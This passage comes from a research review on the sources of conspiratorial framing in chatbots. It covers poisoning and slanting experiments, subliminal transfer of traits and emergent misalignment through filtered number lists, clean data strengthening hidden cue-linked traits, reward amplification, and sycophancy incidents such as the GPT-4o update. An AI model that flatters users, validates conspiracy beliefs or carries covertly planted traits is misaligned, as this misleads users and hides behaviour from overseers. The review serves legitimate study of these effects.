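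Much smaller doses also affected the base models. At 0.001% of tokens, the shift was 3.0 points for the smallest model and 11.2 for the largest. Larger models also train on more text, so the same percentage gave the largest model about 520,000 slanted tokens and the smallest about 26,000. The bigger shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more easily swayed. After SFT, the dose hardly mattered for the largest model, whose preference had shifted by 2 to 3 points whether the slanted text made up 0.001% or 0.1% of the tokens.

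Most of the slanted texts looked like conversations between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, the base models shifted about as much as before, but the two largest models showed almost no effect after SFT. Conspiracy pages rarely look like such conversations, which is a reason to expect ordinary post-training to weaken their influence.

However, the slant in Waight and colleagues' Llama models survived post-training, perhaps partly because the post-training was in English and the main test was in Chinese. The models had also trained on tens of thousands of different articles, whereas Graf and colleagues repeatedly used 40 short texts per company pair. A slant learned from many varied documents may be harder to remove than a preference learned from a few repeated ones, but neither study tested this.

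### The share of false statements

The effect of a false claim also depends on how often the true version appears in the training data. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 simple facts, such as which city is the capital of France. They wrote the statements in several styles, including news reports and forum posts, and varied the proportion that were false.

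When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more they did so over 55% of the time. The share of unclear answers stayed roughly the same, so the models mostly switched answers instead of becoming unsure. Often a model kept the right answer through a long stretch of training and then switched quickly. Churina and colleagues call these preferences "beliefs", but they measured only which of two answers a model favoured.

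These percentages are shares of the statements about a particular fact, not of a whole corpus, because the models trained on nothing else. A few thousand more pages from flat-Earth believers might therefore change very little, whereas in a data void a dozen conspiratorial pages could be nearly all the training data on the topic.

### A story that outlasts its details

Conspiracy theories explain why something happened, unlike simple facts with one right answer. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) came closer to studying such explanations by using real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said they had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

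The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs for each kind of text. The posts made up 1.76% of the added training tokens. The researchers then used 12 prompts to ask for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Only two of the prompts mentioned arson.

| Training text | Answers that claimed arrests for arson |
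| --- | --- |
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The results for the misleading posts varied a lot between the three runs, from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12. Still, 13 of the 15 claims came in reply to prompts that didn't mention arson, so this test resembles a chatbot that brings up a plot unprompted more closely than a two-choice test does.

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. Tian and Rizoiu then wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages described "arrests for arson", 58% of answers repeated that claim if the number given was the correct one, 24, and 67% did if it was 183. When the passages gave 183 but correctly described charges, no answers claimed there were arrests for arson. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only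 12 answers, but the models could clearly learn the misleading story without the false number.

Text matching would do badly here because a search of the training data for "13 people were arrested for arson" would find no exact match, even though the posts caused the answer.

In another experiment, the researchers taught eight models false capital cities. On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. But their yes-or-no answers in a guessing game pointed to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than those of models trained on true capitals. A model's answers to direct questions about a claim are therefore a poor guide to how the claim affects its other answers. A test for conspiratorial framing should include ordinary tasks, such as writing a briefing, as well as questions about the theories.

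The bushfire posts blame a disaster on people who meant harm, but they don't involve powerful plotters or a cover-up. The prompts were also all about the same fires, so the experiment shows only that the models learned a particular story. If they had started blaming arsonists for floods or power cuts, that would have been evidence that they had learned a way of explaining events.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

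The documents described above all have an obvious connection to the behaviour they caused, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) show in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that training data can change a model's behaviour without one. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a correctly formatted number list, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They call this effect *subliminal learning*.

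Emergent misalignment also passed from teacher to student. A teacher fine-tuned on insecure code wrote number lists, and the researchers deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. When a misaligned teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, about 8% of its student's answers were misaligned, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions with no sign of bad intent.

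Cloud and colleagues prove that something like this should happen whenever the teacher and student start from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

1. The teacher learns its trait by changing its parameters by a small amount *t*.
2. This changes its outputs on any data, including number lists, by about *Jt*. Here *J* is a table of how much each output depends on each parameter.
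3. The student trains to match those outputs. If the loss is squared error, its first step *s* is proportional to *JᵀJt*.
4. The overlap between the two changes, *s* · *t*, is then proportional to the squared length of *Jt*, which can't be negative.

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the data are about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on those outputs. If the student starts from different parameters, its *J* is different too and the argument fails. In the experiments, traits generally didn't pass between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably started from the same parameters.

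Researchers dispute how common the effect is outside these experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the parameters. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing. One student chose the wolf 50.4% of the time with matching prompts but only 12.9% with no system prompt at the test, compared with 8.9% before training. Cloud and colleagues got their clearest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public, so the effect may be more robust there.

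Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain much of how web pages in pretraining affect a model. A new model starts from random parameters, so pages written by people or by unrelated chatbots shouldn't pass traits to it this way. The risk is greater in post-training, where developers often fine-tune a model on answers from its own earlier versions or from a sibling. If the model that wrote the answers had a conspiratorial habit, even its mathematics solutions could conceivably pass the habit on, and searching the text would not reveal the source. But nobody has tested this with conspiratorial framing, and the traits tested so far are much simpler.

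### Clean text can strengthen the effect

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where adding harmless text to the training data strengthened the effect of harmful text instead of diluting it. The researchers told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy of the model had written for other users. A new student fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

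The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. In another test, students learned to give outdated bird names when replying to Michael and current names when replying to other people.

| Training examples with the trait | Trait measured | Without clean examples | With clean examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number lists from the German teacher | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names | Answers in the style of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
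| Answers that cheat on a task's scoring | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The percentages are for prompts containing the cue paired with the trait in training. The cue was the name Michael in the first two rows and a system prompt asking the model only to satisfy the grading program in the third.

The explanation is that examples with the trait fit two hypotheses. The German teacher's lists could mean that German goes with number lists or that it goes with Michael. Training tends to settle on the first, because the task is the more prominent feature, and an ordinary question contains no number list to set it off. Clean lists rule out the first hypothesis, which leaves Michael. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple model, in which *L* is the fraction of the trait that shows up on ordinary questions containing the cue:

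*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

Here *p* is the number of examples with the trait, *n* is the number of clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the clean examples are to those with the trait. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the cue. The researchers use illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 examples with the trait give *L* = 3% on their own. Adding 100,000 very similar clean examples raises *L* to 76%, while adding unrelated text (*q* = 0) leaves it at 3%.

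In the German experiment, replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to zero, which fits that last prediction. But the model doesn't explain why one of the two language models learned German from the teacher's lists alone once it had 50,000 or more of them.

Something similar could happen with conspiracy theories. Suppose every post on a vaccine forum describes a plot. A model trained only on those posts might link plots with forum posts in general. Adding sober posts from gardening and football forums would teach it to link plots with vaccines instead, and it might then bring them up more often when asked about vaccines. The sober posts would have helped cause the conspiratorial framing, even though an audit would not flag them.

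If so, how much a group of documents influences a model depends on the rest of the corpus, and the same conspiracy pages could strongly affect one model and barely affect another. Fine-tuning a model on suspect pages alone, as Vetter and colleagues did with their top-ranked pages, could also underestimate their effect. But Clarke and colleagues almost exclusively fine-tuned small language models and didn't test pretraining. A pretraining corpus already contains so much contrasting text that adding more might make little difference.

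### What nobody has tested

There is fairly strong evidence that repeating a claim in training data can affect a model's outputs. Added text can make a model produce a false claim, give a misleading story unprompted or favor a government's position, although later training may remove much of the effect. In each case, researchers tested the model on the subject of the added text or a closely related one. The source account can explain conspiratorial framing in general only if the effect carries over to new subjects like the pool closure.

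Researchers could test this on a modest budget by adapting the Llama experiment. They would write each news story in a plain and a conspiratorial version, continue training one copy of an open model on each set, and give both copies the same post-training. They would then ask both copies about events that appear in neither set. To account for the effect Clarke and colleagues found, they should train some copies on the conspiratorial stories alone and others on those stories mixed with plain ones about different subjects.

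## Comparing the corpus, the base model and the chat model

Adding or removing documents means training new models. Researchers can use less compute by taking a completed training run and measuring the same trait in the pretraining corpus, in the base model, and after each stage of post-training. Pretraining is the likely source if the trait is common in the corpus and visible in the base model, while post-training looks responsible if only the chat model has it.

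No published study appears to have compared the corpus, the base model and the chat model for conspiratorial framing. Two studies have made at least part of this comparison for political leanings, and they reached opposite conclusions.

### Political slant in the corpus

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took large samples of the training data of three open models. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

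| Data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, most of pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino (OLMo 3, end of pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3's SFT examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3's preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

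These ratios are less certain than they look, because political text is rare. In a test on news articles, the classifier labeled 14% of the neutral ones as left- or right-leaning. It should do better on recipes and product pages, but even a 2% error rate on neutral documents would account for about a third of the documents it flagged in Dolma 3. It also missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, which would make the true ratios higher than the measured ones.

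As a check that needs no classifier, the researchers counted pages from 94 popular US news outlets. Left-leaning outlets produced between 80% and 86% of these pages, but they also made up 79% of the outlets on the list.

They then compared the stances of the data and the models on eight policy issues, such as environmental protection and limits on immigration. A corpus's stance on a policy is the number of documents supporting it minus the number opposing it, divided by the total of the two. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the stance is 0.5. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, with varied wording.

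The two sets of stances matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88 across pairs of models and datasets (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). The correlation was already 0.92 between OLMo 3's base model and Dolma 3, and reached 0.96 between the SFT model and the SFT examples. For Pythia it was only 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave so many invalid answers.

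A correlation across eight issues is imprecise. Falcon's was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.46 to 0.98. The pretraining corpora also resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96. RefinedWeb and the Pile match so closely (0.997) that Falcon's opinions must correlate at more than 0.8 with the Pile, which Falcon never trained on. A high correlation therefore can't identify the corpus that a model's opinions came from. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association. They didn't change any training data, whereas Waight and colleagues did in their experiment with Chinese state media.

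### Country preferences that appear after pretraining

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven pairs of open base and chat models. They wrote 79 scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down. They asked each model which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably, and the model had to answer A or B. They used 28 pairs of countries, with the names in both orders.

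They measured preferences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. These are the results for prompts in English:

| Model | Base model | Chat model | Chat model, after giving reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 (China) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
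| Baichuan 2 (China) | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 (China) | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 (China) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3 (US) | −0.73 to −0.15 | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 (US) | −0.73 to −0.15 | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Mistral (France) | −0.73 to −0.15 | −2.77 | −3.27 |

Qwen is by far the clearest case. Its base model was close to neutral, while its chat model favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. The chat model even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", and disfavoured one with an English-sounding name, "Bretherland". It can't have memorised any claims about Zhaodong's disputes, so it must have generalised from something else. A model that attributes the closure of an unknown swimming pool to a plot would be generalising in a similar way.

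The wider pattern is weaker. Bladon and Bent report that six of the seven models moved in the direction of their developer's country or region, but seven coin flips would give a split at least that uneven one time in eight. For the Western models, moving in that direction only means moving away from China. Mistral's chat model disfavoured France when the prompt was in English.

GLM's score rose from −1.47 to −0.10, which counts as a move towards China. But its base model behaved so differently from the others that the researchers suspect it had already been trained on instruction data, and they left it out of their claim that base models are nearly neutral.

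The main analysis also uses only 31 of the 79 scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario if the preferred country changed between the "more justifiably" and "less justifiably" questions, as it should, in at least 70% of model-language combinations. This selection could exaggerate the preferences. A looser rule that kept 75 scenarios gave effects in the same directions, so selection probably doesn't explain the overall result.

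A bigger problem is that a base model may score near zero because it can't do the task. Mistral's base model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score is almost meaningless. The other six base models gave the two letters at least 99%, but a model can produce a letter that depends little on the story. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training creates the preferences or makes existing ones visible to their test.

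### Can both studies be right?

The two studies have no models in common, and they measured different things. A correlation shows whether a model's outputs favour the same policies as its corpus, not how strongly. A base model with weak leanings can therefore correlate with its corpus as closely as a chat model with strong ones. OLMo 3's base model leaned the same way as its chat versions, but more weakly.

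The country scores partly fit this pattern too. Leaving GLM aside, all the base models scored slightly below zero on China, and post-training pushed the three Western models further below. Pretraining may have given those models a slight lean that post-training amplified. Qwen doesn't fit, because post-training gave it a strong preference in the opposite direction.

The political study's results also allow for a large effect from post-training, because the SFT examples were its most slanted data. Some of that slant may be a side effect of safety training. Stereotypes, respect and inclusion are common topics in the political SFT examples, and an answer that politely refuses a prejudiced request could easily count as left-leaning.

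A neutral score for the base model doesn't rule out pretraining as a source of bias either. Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data between two pretrained models, OLMo and T5. One of their tests measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is. The base versions scored 0.04 and −0.03. After fine-tuning on their usual instruction data, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. After the swap, most versions of each model still leaned the same way as before. The base models therefore influenced the direction of the bias after fine-tuning, even though they had shown almost no bias on the test.

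The cause may not be the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also have different architectures. Across all 32 biases, models grouped only loosely by their pretraining. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and by instruction data 0.03.

One part of a trait can also come mostly from pretraining while post-training adds another. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They gave OLMo 3 4,442 such requests at each of four stages of training, asking each one 30 times directly and once in each of 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They call a preference deep if the favourite answer usually stays the same when the request is placed in these situations, and shallow if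 it doesn't.

| Stage | Requests with a strong favourite | Deep | Shallow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 17.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After SFT | 35.8% | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.5% | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Deep preferences hardly increased after pretraining, while shallow ones became almost five times as common. A researcher would therefore attribute most of the preferences to post-training if they asked each question in only one way, but to pretraining if they counted only the deep ones.

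Vo and colleagues found a plausible source in the SFT data for a few of the skewed answers. The base model's most common answer for a big cat was the lion, at 31%. The SFT model answered "tiger" 87% of the time, and its training data included a request for a random big cat with the answer "Tiger". Most skewed answers had no such example, and the researchers suspect that these come from patterns spread over many examples.

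They also argue that deep preferences are harder to remove. Further training on varied answers reduced deep preferences by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But both fell by about 41–42% from their starting levels, so this experiment doesn't support the claim. There is some support from a test of a system prompt written to encourage variety, which cut deep preferences by 15% and shallow ones by 23%.

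### Following stereotypes through training

Comparing one base model with one chat model reveals nothing about when a trait appeared during pretraining. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured social stereotypes, rather than politics or conspiracy theories, in over 780 saved versions of open models. Their main tests use pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability, adjusted for length. These are the scores on one test for the smallest OLMo 2 model:

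| Point in training | Stereotype preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 46.1% |
| 0.5% of the way through pretraining | 54.9% |
| 6.8% of the way through | 58.1% |
| End of main pretraining run | 59.7% |
| After SFT | 59.1% |
| After preference optimisation | 59.9% |
| Finished chat model | 59.7% |

Most of the increase came extremely early, while the model was learning basic language skills, and post-training barely changed the total. But some individual scores moved slightly in opposite directions. Between the end of the main pretraining run and the finished model, the score for race fell from 59.5% to 56.3%, while nationality rose from 53.2% to 57.9%.

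The researchers also checked how often the words in each sentence appeared near each other in a sample of the corpus. The model tended to prefer the stereotype more when its words appeared near each other more often, even after they adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. This association also appeared early in pretraining. It is better evidence of a link to the corpus than a correlation across eight issues because it covers thousands of sentence pairs, but it doesn't prove that the corpus caused the preference.

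Changing the corpus had less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Leaving out Reddit raised the scores for racial stereotypes on one test and lowered them on another.

### The test can favour one stage

Yahia and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions, which gave very different results. The two smaller OLMo 2 models tended strongly to choose particular answer letters, even after post-training. Because the stereotyped answers were spread evenly over the letters, the models' bias scores were near zero, although the sentence pairs showed clear bias.

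The base models in the country study may not be as neutral as they appeared. The study compared probabilities and swapped the order of the countries, which cancels a simple preference for the letter A but can't reveal an opinion in a model that mostly ignores the story.

Sentence pairs have the opposite weakness. Post-training teaches a model how to answer users, but it may barely change the probability the model assigns to an isolated sentence. The stable scores in the table therefore don't show that the chatbot's answers are as stereotyped as the base model's.

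Results also depend on how a test refers to a sensitive subject. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research in which models showed little racial prejudice when a prompt named someone's race, but substantial bias when it signalled race only through African American English, particularly after fine-tuning with human feedback. Similarly, GPT-5.2 rarely argued for conspiracy theories but readily linked everyday events.

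### How to question a base model

A base model hasn't been trained to answer as an assistant, so it might follow a question about the pool with more questions or an angry letter to a newspaper. Researchers can test it for conspiratorial framing in several ways.

| Method | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare probabilities | Gives the model a neutral opening and compares the probabilities of a plain and a conspiratorial continuation | May miss changes in how the chat model answers users |
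| Continue a document | Starts a news report or encyclopedia entry and rates what the model writes | The type of document affects the tone |
| Continue a transcript | Puts the question after a label such as "Q:" and lets the model write the answer | The labels may call up a particular kind of speaker |
| Force a choice | Asks the model to choose between two explanations, A and B | The model may choose a letter for reasons unrelated to the explanations |

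Comparing probabilities is probably the best place to start because the test can be identical at every stage. For each pair of continuations, the score is:

lean = log *P*(conspiratorial) ÷ its length − log *P*(plain) ÷ its length

A single score means little, since one version may simply contain more common words. Changes between stages are more informative. Suppose the average lean is −0.4 in the base model, −0.6 after SFT and −0.3 after preference optimisation. SFT then made the conspiratorial versions relatively less likely, and preference optimisation more than reversed this. The test could use the contrast pairs suggested for influence scores, and would again need hundreds of them.

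But probabilities don't show what a model would write on its own, so the researcher should also collect free answers. The researcher should use several types of document and report the results for each type separately. For transcripts, Vo and colleagues used "Q:" and "A:" labels for their base model, much as Huang and Cai used "User" and "Assistant". A few sample questions and answers on unrelated subjects would make the format clearer, but the sample answers should be plain in tone. The chat model should answer in this format as well as its usual one. If it uses conspiratorial framing only in its usual format, the format is part of the explanation.

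Any forced-choice test needs some questions with an obvious answer. One story could say that the council's engineer found a cracked boiler and that three independent inspectors agreed. Another could say that a court had convicted the council leader of faking the crack to sell the land. If a base model can't identify which story involved a plot, it isn't using the story to answer, so its neutral score on ambiguous cases isn't evidence about its leanings.

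### Measuring conspiratorial framing at every stage

OLMo 3 is a good model for this comparison because its data and saved versions are public. The researcher would need far more than eight topics. With 100 topics, a correlation of 0.88 would have a plausible range of about 0.83 to 0.92. A classifier checked by human readers would estimate how many of the corpus's documents on each topic use conspiratorial framing.

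The researcher would then measure the framing in the model's answers on the same topics, and on new events that the corpus doesn't cover, such as the pool closure. The researcher should also test versions from the middle of pretraining, because developers often finish pretraining on selected text that may include instructions and answers, so the released base model may already have learned something about being an assistant.

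If the base model uses the framing most on the topics where the corpus does, that would support the source account for known theories. The researcher should repeat the comparison with a corpus the model never trained on. If the match is just as good, it reflects something common to web text and doesn't point to particular documents. The researcher also needs several training runs to judge results for single topics. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten runs that differed only in random seed, the overall stereotype score varied by 3.9 percentage points, but the score for physical appearance varied by 19.4.

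The new events are the better test of the incentive account. If the framing first becomes common in answers about them during preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, the rewards are the likely cause, and the next step is to audit them. If it first becomes common during SFT, the example answers should be audited first.

Even if conspiratorial framings clearly increased after pretraining, the base model could still have contributed to them, as the results with swapped instruction data showed. Ruling out its influence would require a removal experiment, which compares two base models that differ only in their pretraining documents.

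## How post-training rewards can favour conspiratorial framing

Post-training rewards can make conspiratorial framing common only if the model already sometimes explains events as plots unprompted, since a reward can't score answers the model never gives, and if those answers score higher than plain ones. No published study appears to have checked whether a chatbot's rewards favour such answers. The best evidence comes from rewards that spread other habits and from conversations in which chatbots agreed with users' conspiratorial beliefs.

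### What a reward does to the odds

A model trained on reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the SFT model. For each prompt, training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × average of log(new probability ÷ old probability)

Both averages are over the new model's answers. The second one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof that the best possible model follows this rule:

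new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so reward − β log(new ÷ old) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging this gives the rule. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

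Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers to a question use conspiratorial framing, and each of them scores 2β more than a plain answer:

- The old odds of the framing are 1 to 99.
- The reward multiplies the first number by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the new odds are 7.4 to 99.
- The new share is 7.4 ÷ 106.4, or about 7%.

| Starting share | Reward advantage of the framing | New share |
| --- | --- | --- |
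| 1% | 2β | 7% |
| 1% | 4β | 36% |
| 1% | −2β | 0.14% |
| 0.01% | 2β | 0.07% |
| 7% | None | 7% |
| 0% | Any | 0% |

Pretraining, with some help from SFT, gives the model its possible framings, and the reward changes how likely each one is. The first and fifth rows end at the same share for opposite reasons, so nobody can tell which applies from the finished chatbot alone.

A mild preference among raters can produce this advantage. The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers that people have compared, and its training assumes that the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds of raters preferring one answer to the other. If raters picked the conspiratorial version 60% of the time, the gap would be log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. With a β of 0.2, that is about the 2β in the example.

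Raters' scores might make conspiratorial framing more common even if raters dislike it on average. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that a behaviour increases if and only if the average of exp(reward ÷ β) is higher for answers that show it than for answers that don't (their β is 1/β here). This average gives great weight to the highest scores. Suppose 1% of answers are conspiratorial. Nine in ten of these score β less than a plain answer, and one in ten, which is especially gripping, scores 4β more. The conspiratorial answers score 0.5β lower on average, yet their share rises to 5.5%.

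Real training only approximates this optimum. The formula also treats every prompt separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a reward given on one kind of prompt can change its answers to another kind.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the clearest public account of a company tracing a verbal habit to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in whimsical metaphors. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that it was concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. These made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so on average a Nerdy response mentioned goblins roughly 78 times as often as other responses did.

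That figure alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible, because the instruction to use playful language in the Nerdy system prompt could also explain it. OpenAI therefore compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with its other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers mentioning these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

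OpenAI also tracked how often the model mentioned goblins over training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Developers had applied the reward only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Reusing the model's own answers as SFT examples probably helped the habit spread, since a search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

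Under the formula, if a model trained on rewarded answers is trained for another round with the same reward, the odds of a framing are multiplied by the same factor again. A framing that went from 1% to 7% in the first round would reach 36% in the second.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it kept the habit of mentioning creatures even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For the coding tool Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they are clearly relevant, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

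The evidence for this causal chain is incomplete. OpenAI gives the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creatures, but not the size of the advantage. It reports no training run that differed only in the reward. It also did not look for the pretraining text from which the model first learned to put goblins in metaphors, so the investigation explains why the habit grew but not where it came from.

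Conspiratorial framing could spread in the same way. The Nerdy prompt also included an instruction to undercut pretension, and a reward for an irreverent personality might easily favour hints that officials are lying. Those hints could then appear in answers to users who never chose that personality. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be harder to notice than the mentions of goblins because a word search can't reliably find insinuations.

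### Rewards for agreeing with the user

Many users bring conspiracy theories to the conversation, so rewarding agreement is an obvious possible cause of conspiratorial framing. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked an assistant with 52 billion parameters during reinforcement learning. The assistant became more likely to adjust its feedback and answers to suit users' views, but how often it repeated their mistakes showed no clear trend.

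Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all of them with the reward models. Corrections had the higher average score for most questions, but agreement scored higher for 30–40% of them.

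They also used best-of-*N* sampling to test whether these scores predict behaviour. In this method, a model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As *N* grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward had favoured it and less common on the others. This is good evidence that the direction of the reward matters, although best-of-*N* only selects answers and doesn't train the model.

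In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A model's total reward is a weighted combination, so adding a new reward can reduce the influence of the others even if they stay the same.

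OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish separate tests of each change. Its pre-launch checks did not specifically measure sycophancy. A trial with a few users went well, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI did not report on conspiracy theories, but a model that validates doubts and fuels anger would probably be bad at talking people out of them.

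### Training for warmth

The best measurements on conspiracy content come from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five chat models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

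One of their tests has 125 questions about conspiracy theories and disinformation. The warm models answered these questions incorrectly 5.4 percentage points more often than the original models. This was a smaller increase than on medical questions (8.6 points), but the largest in relative terms, because the original models rarely got the conspiracy questions wrong. Some warm models cast doubt on the Apollo moon landings and Hitler's fate, according to the project's web page (2026).

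Across all four tests, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Fine-tuning three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same answers had no such effect, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training had not simply broken their safeguards.

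The rewriting was meant to preserve the facts, so the examples should not have taught the models any new conspiracy theories. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why the errors increased anyway. In human writing, warmth often goes with avoiding disagreement, and a model might learn both together. Alternatively, human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in the models' earlier training. The first explanation would trace the errors to pretraining and the second to rewards, but the experiment can't show which is right. Repeating it on base models would help, because raters have never scored their answers.

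Even so, a developer who rewards friendliness might unintentionally make a model more likely to agree with conspiracy theories. The warm models' errors could also be factual mistakes that don't involve a conspiracy, so the 5.4 points don't measure conspiratorial framing.

### Long conversations with believers

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found conspiratorial framing in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The study used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, or about 1,100, Claude's answers had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

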